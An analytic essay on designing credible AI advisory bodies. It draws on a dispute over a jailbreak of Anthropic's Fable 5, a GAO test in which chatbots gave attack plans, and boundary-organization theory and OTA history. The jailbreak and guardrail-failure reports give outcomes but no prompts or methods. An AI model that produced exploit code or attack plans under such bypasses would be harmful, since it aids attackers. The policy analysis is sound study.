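# Designing Credible Technical Advisory Bodies for AI

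## What technical advisory bodies for AI do and who must believe them

A technical advisory body provides technical findings to policymakers but does not make policy itself. Bodies that advise on artificial intelligence (AI) try to establish what AI systems can do, how dangerous they are and what is likely to come next. Governments, AI developers and the public can all use these findings, but they often hope for different ones.

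### The Fable 5 dispute

On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside the country or out. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. With those prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one.

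Everyone in the dispute needed the answer to the same technical question: did the bypass give an attacker anything that was not already available elsewhere? Anthropic said it did not. It ran the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones could spot the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. A Trump adviser said the government had warned the company about the bypass and the company had refused to fix it (James, 2026, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). Roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders sided with the company on the order, though not on everything else, and argued that the order disarmed the people who defend networks (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*).

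The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. By then, researchers at the department's AI testing center (then CAISI, now CAISSI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and, Anthropic reported, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the same weeks as work "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The order looks like a mistake if the old safeguards were already that strong, but it looks like it worked if the government approved the model only after a repair. Neither statement includes the tests themselves, and the testers' verdict came through the company they had examined.

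### Advising, regulating, auditing, lobbying

The Commerce Department was regulating in June when it gave Anthropic an order the company had to obey. The testers were advising, because they supplied findings that other people acted on. An auditor has the narrower job of checking a firm against an existing standard. Lobbyists may bring sound technical information, but their client's interest determines in advance which conclusion it will support. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in one year, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million combined, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

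Legislation can turn an advisory body into a regulator. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that new legislation could empower CAISSI to determine when a pause in AI training is warranted, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). That power would make the center at least partly a regulator. Every test result would then threaten a company with a commercial loss, so companies would have much more reason to dispute the results, and the center would find it hard to keep relying on them to hand over models voluntarily.

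Advisers on AI have two main methods. One is evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, ran a simple one on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that the four chatbots' guardrails failed to stop GAO investigators from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks. How much this failure matters depends on a comparison, for example with what the same investigators could have put together from a search engine. Anthropic based its defense of Fable 5 on a comparison of this sort.

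Forecasting means putting a probability on something that has not happened yet. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a Chinese company will match Mythos 5's hacking ability within six months. An official considering holding back the American model would want to know this, because it helps in estimating how much time the restriction would gain. The outcome cannot really show whether a single forecast like this was right or wrong. But about thirty of every hundred events that the forecaster rated at 30% should happen, and calibration is how closely the forecaster's probabilities match how often the events occur.

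### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

A correct finding can still go unused. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, identified three qualities that technical information needs in order to influence decisions. Credibility is whether an audience believes the findings are technically sound. Relevance, which they call salience, is whether the findings answer a question the audience faces, in time to be used. Legitimacy is whether an audience thinks the body produced the findings fairly and considered the audience's interests and values. Different audiences can judge the same report differently, so it may be credible to engineers but not to senators, or legitimate in Washington but not in London. Cash and colleagues found that a serious shortfall in any one of these qualities was often enough to keep the information from influencing decisions.

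For example, a Senate committee that has to vote on restricting a new model might ask an advisory body whether the model could help an amateur shut down a water utility.

Suppose the body consults both parties and the affected companies about the questions, runs excellent tests, and delivers its report fourteen months later. By then the committee has voted and the company has replaced the model twice. Nobody doubts or resents the report, but it is too late to be useful.

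Suppose the report follows the same consultation and arrives a week before the vote, but the testers had only two days with the model and gave up after a few refusals. The following weekend, a graduate student gets the model to produce the dangerous instructions. Engineers will not believe the report, even though it was fair and on time.

Finally, suppose that the tests and timing are excellent, but the majority's staff wrote the questions alone and left out a rival model whose maker is friendly with the majority. The minority can accept every number in the report and still ignore the report when voting.

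### What each audience can withhold

An advisory body has very little power of its own. It runs on things that other people give it, and they can stop.

Legislators fund advisory bodies and can stop funding them. The US Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, when it cost $22 million a year by Transformer's figure. Majorities change, so a body that only one party trusts has secure funding only while that party has the votes. There is some demand for advice in both parties. CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, together urged the administration to require independent testing of AI models. But Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative staff in AI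 policy, told Transformer that technical talent is scarce in general and "especially on the right". A body that hired the best people available might therefore look partisan to Republicans, even if nobody intended that.

The executive branch controls how much authority a technical advisory body has and, if the body is inside the branch, what it publishes. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework under which developers may offer the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners (Reuters, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). The White House finalized its framework for testing models' hacking ability in August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026), but had still not released the text on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing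 AI models remains hidden*). If the White House controls what a testing center publishes, the center could do flawless work that the public never sees.

The executive can also use technical findings in ways that damage trust in them. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, and officials then approved access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). Reuters reported that critics called the choice of "trusted" companies unfair and opaque. Their complaint was about legitimacy, so more accurate tests of GPT-5.6 would not have answered it.

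Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot, but evaluators need the company to give them access to an unreleased model or one with its safeguards removed. When the Fable 5 dispute ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside the evaluators and a "significant" allocation of computing power. CyberScoop reported that later in the year it gave outside evaluators "employee-like access". Such offers make better tests possible, but a company can usually withdraw what it has volunteered. The government has some leverage to prevent this that few private evaluators have. Reuters reported that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back a license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

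Scientists can decline to serve on a panel or review a draft, and they can dispute a finding in public, as the hundred cybersecurity leaders disputed the June order within days. A body that loses scientists' support also loses its best means of persuading everybody else, because most politicians cannot check a technical claim and have to judge it by who endorses it.

Foreign governments can keep their own testers' results to themselves and refuse to rely on anyone else's. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). It wanted an American review first (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). A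 British minister who has to rely on Washington's assessment of a model's safety has lost an independent check on it and has less reason to share what British testers learn.

The public's leverage works more slowly, through voters who can punish politicians for relying on advice the voters distrust. CyberScoop described the November 2026 midterm elections as defined partly by a backlash against AI, data centers and Silicon Valley's influence on policy. A body that looks like an arm of the industry would struggle to win these voters' trust, however good its tests. Yet the confidentiality promises that persuade companies to grant access tend to make a body look that way.

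### Why AI is a hard subject for advice

Other fields face these difficulties too. Drug companies run the trials of their own drugs, and intelligence agencies ask people to believe claims based on evidence they will not show. AI combines these problems, and AI systems change much faster than drugs do.

The first difficulty is that the firms hold much of the evidence and the talent. Many of the people who understand AI best work for the companies with the most at stake in its regulation. Congress cannot match their salaries, and company briefings fill the gap in its expertise, as Transformer described. In the Fable 5 case, Amazon's researchers found the problem, Anthropic's researchers argued that it was minor, and the two companies are now drafting a scale for judging such problems with Microsoft and Google. When OpenAI delayed its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of its own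 researchers' concerns, its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), a standard that OpenAI had set itself.

Results also go out of date within months. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.1 Astra between June and September. A model may also change while keeping its name. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a different filter, so a test of its safeguards from mid-June no longer applied to the current product. An advisory body can't easily ask everyone to wait, either. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, yet six weeks is a short time for a careful study. Governments that wait for clear evidence may find that their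 chance to act has passed, according to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI (UN, 2026).

Test methods are also immature. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), government testers, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and found no universal bypass. Three days after the release, the government had nonetheless received a report of a narrow one. Evaluations provide much stronger evidence that a model can do something than that it cannot, because finding a weakness depends on the testers' skill and patience.

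Testers who find a bypass may still disagree about what it means. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry has no common way to describe how severe a bypass is, and governments have no agreed standard for when to act. The scale that Anthropic and its partners propose would score four things: how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it. The bypass in Amazon's report would presumably score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same work. The criteria seem sensible, but they would be more persuasive if they came from an organization whose own products would not be scored on them.

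Some findings are dangerous to publish. A full account of the Fable 5 bypass, or of the attack plans that GAO's investigators obtained, could help the people it warns about. In cybersecurity, secrecy also hampers defenders, because the same tools aid attackers and defenders, as Stokel-Walker (2026) pointed out in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*. And a body that withholds its evidence is asking for trust where scientists would normally ask to check. Outsiders can't tell whether it is withholding a dangerous finding or a weak one. On the day of the order, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass.

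### The kinds of body

Five kinds of organization now try to give advice under these conditions, or have tried:

- Legislative offices, such as OTA and the GAO team that has taken over part of its work, write assessments for lawmakers.
- Government testing centers, chiefly CAISSI and UK AISI, run evaluations from inside the executive branch.
- Private evaluators, such as the research organization METR, test models largely by agreement with the companies that make them.
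- International panels, such as the UN's, with 40 members, assess the state of the science for many governments at once.
- Forecasting bodies collect probabilities about future events and score them against what happens.

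## Theories of organizations between science and politics

Sociologists and political scientists studied technical advice long before anyone needed advice about AI, mostly through cases in environmental regulation, medicine and farming. They wanted to know how an organization can keep the trust of people who disagree about policy, and they started from the older question of what separates science from non-science.

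### Who draws the line around science

Philosophers had looked for a method that every science uses and nothing else does. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn looked at how scientists themselves distinguish science from non-science, and in 1983 he called this activity boundary work. In one of his examples, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall described science as practical and grounded in fact when he was competing with the clergy for public authority, but as theoretical and pursued for its own sake when he was competing with engineers.

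The political scientist David Guston (2001) argued in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* that science contains some values and politics contains some reasoning, so where the line between them falls depends on circumstances and on what people gain by drawing it there.

Whether a question counts as technical matters to an adviser, because experts get to answer the questions that everybody accepts as technical and elected officials get the rest. In the Fable 5 dispute, it was a technical question whether weaker models could write the same exploit code, but whether that made the bypass tolerable depended partly on how much risk is acceptable. Anyone who presents the second question as purely technical is in effect saying that experts should decide it.

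Governments were traditionally advised to keep science and politics separate, with scientists establishing the facts before officials decided. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law, found that the scientific advisers of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration rarely worked this way. Miller's *Boundary Organizations* (2006) recounts that their work almost always depended on settings where people negotiated its technical and political parts together. Afterwards, they often had to work hard to make science and politics look as if they had been separate all along.

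Strict separation would fail because an adviser can't say whether the evidence against a chemical is strong enough without knowing what decision it must support. A ban requires stronger evidence than an order for another study. But officials who can discuss this standard with advisers can also pressure them to find that the evidence meets it. Guston accepted Jasanoff's view that some blurring of the boundary between science and politics makes for better policy, but he thought there was no account of how much blurring helps and how much does damage.

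### Answering to both sides

Guston's solution was the boundary organization, a body that works between science and politics and answers to both. He drew on principal-agent theory, which economists use to analyze what happens when one person hires another for a job the first cannot do or easily check. The principal gives out the task, money or authority and can punish failure, but the agent who does the work knows more about it.

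*Between Politics and Science* (Guston, 2000) applies principal-agent theory to research funding, with politicians as the principal and scientists as the agent. The principal may choose the wrong agent because it cannot judge who is good (adverse selection). Once hired, the agent may cheat or slack off because the principal cannot see what it is doing (moral hazard). Both problems are severe for politicians who fund a laboratory, because they can't tell laziness from bad luck and basic knowledge has no market price to guide them. For about three decades after the Second World War, the US government mostly trusted scientists to police themselves and assumed that basic research would lead to useful products without much help.

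Guston's *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000) describes an office that replaced some of this trust. In the late 1970s Congress suspected that the economy was doing poorly partly because publicly funded research was producing too few commercial innovations. Laws passed in 1980 and 1986 moved patent rights from the government to the institutions and researchers that made the inventions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, set up an Office of Technology Transfer to put this into practice.

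Suppose an NIH scientist discovers something that might become a drug. Lawyers in the technology transfer office help patent it, and the office's marketing and licensing staff look for a company that will pay to develop it. The scientist gets credit for the discovery, contacts in industry and a share of the royalties. Politicians can count patents, licenses and royalty income as evidence that research money helps the economy. Sociologists call something like the patent a boundary object, meaning that people on each side can use it for their own purposes without having to agree on what it is for.

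Guston (1999), in *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science*, concluded that the Office of Technology Transfer kept the boundary stable by serving both politicians and scientists well as their agent, so neither had much reason to attack it. He hypothesized that such organizations are common between politics and science.

A workshop then looked for more boundary organizations. Its report, *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000), sets out three criteria. A boundary organization gives people a place and sometimes a reason to make boundary objects; it involves people from both science and politics, along with professionals who mediate between them; and it is separately accountable to each side. Guston granted that politics can intrude on science in these organizations, and science on politics.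 He described both as slippery slopes, but argued that an organization avoids them because it is tied to both sides.

The NIH office is a fairly easy case for this theory because politicians and researchers both wanted more patents, and the office was not asked to report that a favored program was dangerous. An advisory body, by contrast, produces findings that one of its principals may strongly dislike.

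The Health Effects Institute, one of the workshop's five cases, grew out of a dispute in the late 1970s between the EPA and the car industry over emissions standards and the science behind them. Congress had required the industry to prove that its vehicles did not threaten public health, but the EPA had little reason to trust research from carmakers. An executive at the engine company Cummins and an EPA official persuaded both sides to pay about $3 million each for an independent institute. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, chaired its board.

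The sponsors, the EPA and the carmakers, approved the board's members, but the board then acted independently. The sponsors also told the institute what research they needed. A research committee then chose the projects and investigators, and a separate review committee wrote a critique of the results, which the institute published with the investigators' report. The sponsors could therefore influence what was studied but had no obvious way to influence the findings.

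In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the institute and found its research high in quality but lacking in relevance and timeliness. It recommended that the institute find sponsors outside the car industry and relax the idea that its funding had to balance. The double dependence seems to have protected the institute's credibility, but it did not make the research useful. The Academy's criticism deserves more weight than the workshop's favorable account, because Charles Powers, the former Cummins executive, co-wrote the workshop report.

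Guston and colleagues also stretched the idea to cover OTA, whose opposed principals were Democrats and Republicans. The explanation of OTA's neutrality is the political scientist Bruce Bimber's. It differs from the claim about NIH because both principals are politicians. On both accounts, a body should be safest when the people who can punish it want different things.

### When people use technical information

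Cash and colleagues arrived at the criteria of credibility, relevance and legitimacy partly by comparing cases from groundwater management on the US Great Plains, forecasting of El Niño (a periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall), crop breeding at an international maize and wheat center, and North Atlantic fisheries.

The groundwater case is the most detailed. David Cash interviewed more than 80 scientists, officials, advisers and farmers, and surveyed 220 county extension agents, who bring university research to farmers. In southwest Nebraska, the manager of a local water district and a county agent organized a project to build a computer model of the aquifer. Farmers and state officials supplied the questions, such as what would happen to the water level if the district capped pumping or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal and university scientists built the model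 and had other scientists review it, and district technicians measured the wells. The county agent answered to both a county committee and the state university.

Several water districts in Texas had also realized by the late 1990s that they needed to limit pumping. But they had no close ties to the university researchers, federal scientists or state managers who could have built a model with them. They were ready to regulate but had nothing that would persuade their farmers that the limits were worthwhile.

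The forecasting cases show a similar contrast. A center serving Hawaii, Guam and other Pacific islands met regularly with water managers, farmers and emergency officials, and used their local rainfall and streamflow data in its forecasts. Southern Africa had no such center. An American climate institute tried to fill part of the gap but struggled because it was foreign. Many farmers in the region got forecasts late and did not know how to interpret them.

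The cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador is a case where scientific advice failed. Before the stocks collapsed, Canadian scientists estimated their size using catch data from the offshore fleet. Inshore fishermen were catching fewer and fewer fish, but the assessment had no way to include what they saw. The fishermen also distrusted the scientific advisory committee because it was part of a fisheries department that they considered politicized. Their main complaint was about fairness, but including their evidence would also have made the estimate more accurate, so a more legitimate process would probably have been more credible too. The department later opened its assessments to more people, and preliminary interviews suggested that trust improved.

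Cash and colleagues concluded from these cases and from workshops with practitioners that information must meet a threshold for each of the three qualities with several audiences at once. The thresholds vary between issues and over time. For example, the US national assessment of climate change began with regional groups who helped choose the questions, and only later turned to more selective work by experts. Cash and colleagues said they had found no formula for balancing the three qualities.

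Their follow-up, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), made the central claim that efforts to apply science are more likely to be effective when they raise all three qualities together. It drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on eruption warnings. The follow-up also named communication, translation and mediation as functions that help information cross a boundary.

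Communication has to go both ways and continue over a long period. At the Pacific center's meetings, water managers learned about El Niño, and forecasters learned which variables the managers cared about. A body that sends out a finished report and then takes questions has missed the chance to learn what its users care about.

Translation deals with jargon and with different ideas of what a statement means. Forecasters in southern Africa had trouble presenting probabilities in a form that farmers could use. The same problem would arise if a testing center told a minister that a model had passed 60% of a set of hacking tasks. The minister would need to know what somebody could do with the model.

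Mediation is needed because the parties' interests conflict, and clearer language will not change that. The mediators in Nebraska made sure that farmers' questions reached the scientists and that the scientists kept control of the research. Cash and colleagues call this a selectively permeable boundary. It partly answers Guston's worry about how much blurring is safe: users should help choose the questions but have no say in the results.

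### What relevance can cost

Increasing credibility, relevance or legitimacy can reduce one of the other two. *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues, 2013) draws examples from two workshops and eight interviews with scientists and policymakers who worked on biodiversity. One example concerns the third Global Biodiversity Outlook, a report for the governments that belong to the UN's biodiversity treaty.

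The scientists had scenarios for how fast species would go extinct, and they considered the uncertainty in these scenarios one of their key findings. Policymakers wanted strong messages and information about tipping points, beyond which an ecosystem changes abruptly. The summary of the report left the uncertainties out. One of the scientists involved said that the clear tipping points made the issue more concrete for the delegates, which is a gain in relevance, but felt that the science had become less credible. This is one participant's impression, and nobody measured whether other scientists trusted the report less. But the effect is plausible, because delegates find statements easiest to use without qualifications, and specialists will notice that the qualifications are missing.

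Timing may also matter. Policymakers pressed a project called The Economics of Ecosystems and Biodiversity for figures in euros before the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009. A participant recalled that it was sometimes hard to find the science to support them. Once the figures had won the project an audience, it could be more cautious and say more about uncertainty. But politicians may commit themselves to the early numbers and not want to hear the later ones. Sarkki, Tinch and colleagues (2015), in *Adding 'iterativity' to the credibility, relevance, legitimacy*, proposed a fourth quality to capture such changes over time.

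The need for speed causes similar trouble. A policymaker at one of the workshops said that officials could not wait three years for a study and its peer-reviewed papers. But the UN climate panel's 2007 report included an unjustified projection that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and the panel's opponents used the error to attack its whole review process.

Some steps improve two qualities at once. When the Pacific center used local data, water managers found its forecasts both more useful and more believable. Plant breeders had kept farmers out of their trials to protect the credibility of their experiments, and they produced crops that farmers did not like to eat or could not store. The breeding center in Cash and colleagues' study was trying ways to include farmers while keeping controlled tests, but it was too early to know the results.

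### How strong the evidence is

The framework is popular enough that the UN's biodiversity panel adopted its three terms. This is some evidence that practitioners find the terms helpful, but much weaker evidence that the theory is true.

People use the terms credibility, relevance and legitimacy inconsistently, as Ulrich Heink and colleagues noted in 2015. Cash and colleagues treat all three as judgments that an audience makes. Sarkki and colleagues define relevance as how well a body responds to the needs of policy and society, which an outsider could assess without asking the audience. The terms also overlap. Cash and colleagues note that people who cannot check a finding judge its credibility by the process behind it, especially whether "interests" or "science" determined the result. But people also judge legitimacy by whether the process was biased. If a senator says that AI companies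 control a testing center, the complaint could count as a doubt about either credibility or legitimacy. Two researchers could then reach different conclusions about which quality had failed in the same case.

The three qualities may also reflect what scientists think should matter. Dunn and Laing (2017), in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, conducted more than seventy interviews with policymakers about urban water. They concluded that applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility fit the policymakers' needs better. Most of these are aspects of relevance that a manager could act on, which suggests that advisers should pay more attention to deadlines and readable reports than they do. Credibility and legitimacy may still matter, because urban water managers may be able to take them for granted in a way that people who advise on AI cannot.

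The most serious weakness is in the framework's account of cause and effect, which can explain almost any failure afterwards because nobody has said in advance where the thresholds lie. A researcher who already knows that officials ignored a report can nearly always find something about it that was irrelevant or unfair. Cash and colleagues also had no common scale for how far information influenced decisions, and they developed the framework partly from the same cases they used to illustrate it.

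The comparison of Nebraska with Texas is better than this, since the districts faced a similar problem and differed in whether intermediaries connected them to scientists. But the two states also have different groundwater laws, and a district with stronger powers has more reason to build a model. Causation might even run the other way, because people who already trust one another find it easier to set up a mediating body.

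Scholars in the field have mostly been frank about this. Guston and colleagues called their workshop a "plausibility probe" rather than a formal test. Miller described the design principles from a later workshop as "hypotheses, at best" and pointed out that many things besides the advice determine whether a policy succeeds. Hansson and Polk (2018), in *Assessing the impact of transdisciplinary research*, likewise said that the main difficulty in evaluating research done jointly with its users is attribution, or linking a change in society to the research that supposedly caused it.

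Cash and Belloy (2020), in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World of Knowledge*, defended the framework against newer pressures, including digital technology, demands for equity and a "post-truth" politics in which shared standards of evidence break down. They concluded from what they called tentative explorations that it was still useful. But Cash was reviewing his own theory, and tentative explorations are not enough to answer the objection about cause. Their model does have audiences help produce the knowledge, which is sensible in a polarized country because people who helped choose a test may find it harder to dismiss the result.

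Another response is to claim less for the theory. *Toward a general theory of boundary work* (Clark, Tomich and colleagues, 2010) examines international programs on farming and natural resources and concludes that different kinds of boundary work need different kinds of support. So a design that suits a center that tests models may not suit a panel that summarizes research for a hundred governments. This view is more realistic, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a body that failed may just have had the wrong design for its type.

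### Uneven masters and hidden values

Guston's theory assumes that a body answers to two sides, science and politics, and that they have about equal influence on it. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making*, a critique from international relations, argues that this does not hold for global bodies, where scientists, policymakers and other interested parties do not occupy neatly separate spaces and politics is more likely to shape science than the reverse. Miller, who is more sympathetic to the theory, thinks it reflects the United States, where people insist unusually hard on keeping science and politics pure. He describes the boundary between the two as a borderland.

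The objection has particular force for AI. Guston's scheme puts scientists on one side and politicians on the other, but so many AI scientists work for developers that a body answering to "the scientific community" might in practice be answering to those firms. A testing center also has to stop work at once if it loses its budget or its access to a model, but not if it loses the goodwill of academics. A body that depends much more on one side than the other should drift toward that side. Guston's reasoning implies the same, so the objection limits where his theory applies without refuting it.

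A body with perfectly balanced masters would still have to make value judgments. Miller gives the example of the rules for counting a country's greenhouse gas emissions. At one point the rules included methane from cows and excluded methane from deer, on the argument that countries are responsible for farming and not for wild animals. The measurements were scientific, but somebody had to decide what a country is responsible for, and the final total gave no sign of that decision. (The rule also ignored deer farms.)

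Testers of AI models have to decide whether to compare a model with a search engine or with other models, whether to assume its user is a novice or an expert, and whether to spend their limited time on bioweapons or on fraud. Each choice affects how dangerous the model looks. If the testers call their report neutral, readers may mistake these choices for facts.

Defenders of boundary organizations can reply that this is why the questions need negotiating. A workshop summarized by the European Environment Agency recommended that reports state their assumptions and choices of focus explicitly. Miller would go further and have a body try several ways of framing the problem. Both ideas seem right, but a body that lists its value judgments shows critics what to attack, and it may look less neutral to a hostile legislature than a competitor that does not disclose its own.

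### The honest broker

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, proposed a different ideal in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He distinguished several roles for experts. An issue advocate uses science to argue for one course of action, which narrows the choice of policies. An honest broker widens or at least clarifies that choice by setting out a range of policies and what is known about the likely results of each. Pielke objected to experts who advocate a policy while claiming only to report scientific findings, not to advocacy itself.

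Guston judges a boundary organization by whether it satisfies the principals on both sides, while Pielke judges an honest broker by whether decision makers understand more of their options, including some they would rather not consider. A body can often meet both standards, since a report with many options offers something to everyone. The standards conflict when all the principals dislike the same option. A boundary organization could then satisfy them by leaving that option out, but it would fail by Pielke's standard.

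Participants in the European workshop disagreed about whether assessments should recommend policies. Some opposed it because it would mix science with politics. Others thought that some signal about policy was unavoidable in any report that helps to frame an issue. One suggestion was to include the policy options already under consideration and assess their effects. This is close to honest brokering, except that somebody else has chosen the options.

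A range of options can help officials choose well, but it can also help them avoid blame. One policymaker told Sarkki and colleagues that the idea that officials can't deal with ambiguity is "completely wrong". Officials may find it harder when scientists present a result as absolute truth, because then they can only accept or reject it. In fisheries, however, scientists have offered ranges of options, and policymakers have often chosen the most optimistic one or gone beyond it, which contributed to the serious depletion of many stocks. Some people then blamed the scientists.

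Decision-makers probably need a narrower range of advice as a decision approaches. A legislature starting to think about dangerous AI capabilities could use a broad survey of what other countries do and what might go wrong. An official who has to decide by Friday whether a model may go on sale needs a much narrower answer, with its uncertainty stated.

### Predictions about AI bodies

These theories are worth testing on AI advisory bodies, but only if the tests could show them to be wrong. Researchers would have to record what each audience thinks of a body before a decision, rather than infer distrust afterwards because nobody used the report. It would also help to state beforehand what evidence would count against each claim.

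If Guston is right, we would expect a testing center that gets its money, staff and permission to publish from one government department to slant its public findings toward that department's policy. We would expect less slanting from a body that also depends on people who would punish it for this. A center that repeatedly embarrassed its own minister and kept its budget would be evidence against him. So would an evaluator funded equally by companies and their critics that still went easy on the companies. Having several principals should reduce slanting only if they want different things. An evaluator that depends on three AI developers should behave as if it had one principal, because the developers have much the same interest.

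Cash and colleagues' thresholds imply that even a technically excellent report will not influence an audience that considers it unfair or late. This claim would be less plausible if legislators who had attacked a body as biased later wrote its findings into law, or if a body's influence rose and fell with the accuracy of its work, whatever its audiences thought of its fairness.

The selectively permeable boundary should matter especially for international panels. If a panel lets governments help choose the questions but excludes them from the analysis, they are likely to use it more than a panel that chooses its own questions, and to trust it more than one that lets them edit the results. If a completely insulated panel had just as much influence, that would suggest the consultation was unnecessary.

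If testing centers face a trade-off between relevance and credibility, then as a center's reports get shorter, come out faster and lose their caveats, officials are likely to use them more and outside specialists are likely to trust them less. If specialists' trust did not fall, the biodiversity examples would be a poor guide to AI, perhaps because outsiders can check some results by rerunning the tests on a released model.

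Finally, AI policy could help show whether advisory bodies behave as Guston's account predicts or as Pielke's ideal requires. Suppose that both parties and all the large developers dislike a pause in training. A body that survives by pleasing them should tend to leave a pause out of its list of options, while an honest broker would include it and describe its drawbacks. If bodies with opposed principals regularly analyze options that none of the principals wants, the need to please principals explains less of the bodies' behavior than Guston supposed.

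## How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

For more than twenty years, OTA had to satisfy both Democrats and Republicans, and either party could cause problems for it. But when Congress designed the office, its members worried more about the president than about the other party.

### Advice that the president did not control

In the early 1960s Congress was approving a fast-growing science budget that its members could not evaluate. Senator Edward Bartlett, an Alaska Democrat, complained in 1963 that committees often got expert advice from the scientists who had thought up a program and would spend the money if it passed. He introduced a bill to give Congress its own science office, but the bill never reached the floor.

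Representative Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on science, was worried about pollution and other side effects of technology. From 1966 he promoted "technology assessment", which would warn Congress of such effects in advance. Some business leaders thought this meant regulation, and critics called it "technology arrestment". The economist Larry Ruff told the subcommittee that no committee could work out all the effects of a technology, even a past one, and that Congress should charge polluters a fee instead. Daddario replied that he wanted information and had no plans to regulate every gadget. He and his allies then put more emphasis on Congress's need for a source of advice independent of the executive branch. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, concluded that this wish for independence was the most important reason for creating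 OTA.

The House debate of February 1972 supports him. Charles Mosher, a senior Republican on the science committee, said that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". But under the draft bill, the president would have appointed four of the eleven members of the office's board. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, thought three more would be under the president's influence, and proposed a board made up entirely of members of Congress. The House accepted his amendment and passed the bill 256 to 118. Most Democrats voted for it, while Republicans split, with 76 in favor and 79 against. President Nixon signed it that October, and OTA began work in earnest in early 1974.

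### The rules in the statute

The *Technology Assessment Act of 1972* put OTA under a Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, with three members of each party from each chamber. OTA's director also sat on the board but had no vote, so neither party could win a party-line vote, regardless of election results. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board appointed the director for six years but could remove him sooner, so the term gave him less protection than its length suggested.

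A committee chair could request a study for themselves or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board, or the director in consultation with the board, could also start one. Ordinary members of Congress had no right to request one on their own. Mosher had defended this restriction by arguing that OTA's studies would be too large to undertake at the request of individual members.

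OTA had an advisory council of twelve. The board chose ten of them from the public for their scientific or other experience, and the other two were the heads of GAO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the part of the Library of Congress that answers lawmakers' questions. Executive agencies had to give OTA any information it asked for, and the board could subpoena witnesses and documents. OTA could hire contractors and borrow agency staff, but it could not run its own laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities.

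These rules left much unsettled in practice, and the advisory council lost influence early. The board's first chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, wanted a study of generic drugs because manufacturers and government experts had given his subcommittee contradictory testimony. The council was supposed to comment on proposed studies, but it was not due to meet for another month, and the board went ahead without it. Kunkle recounts that the council's chairman, the physicist Harold Brown, resigned in 1975 after the board had sidelined the council.

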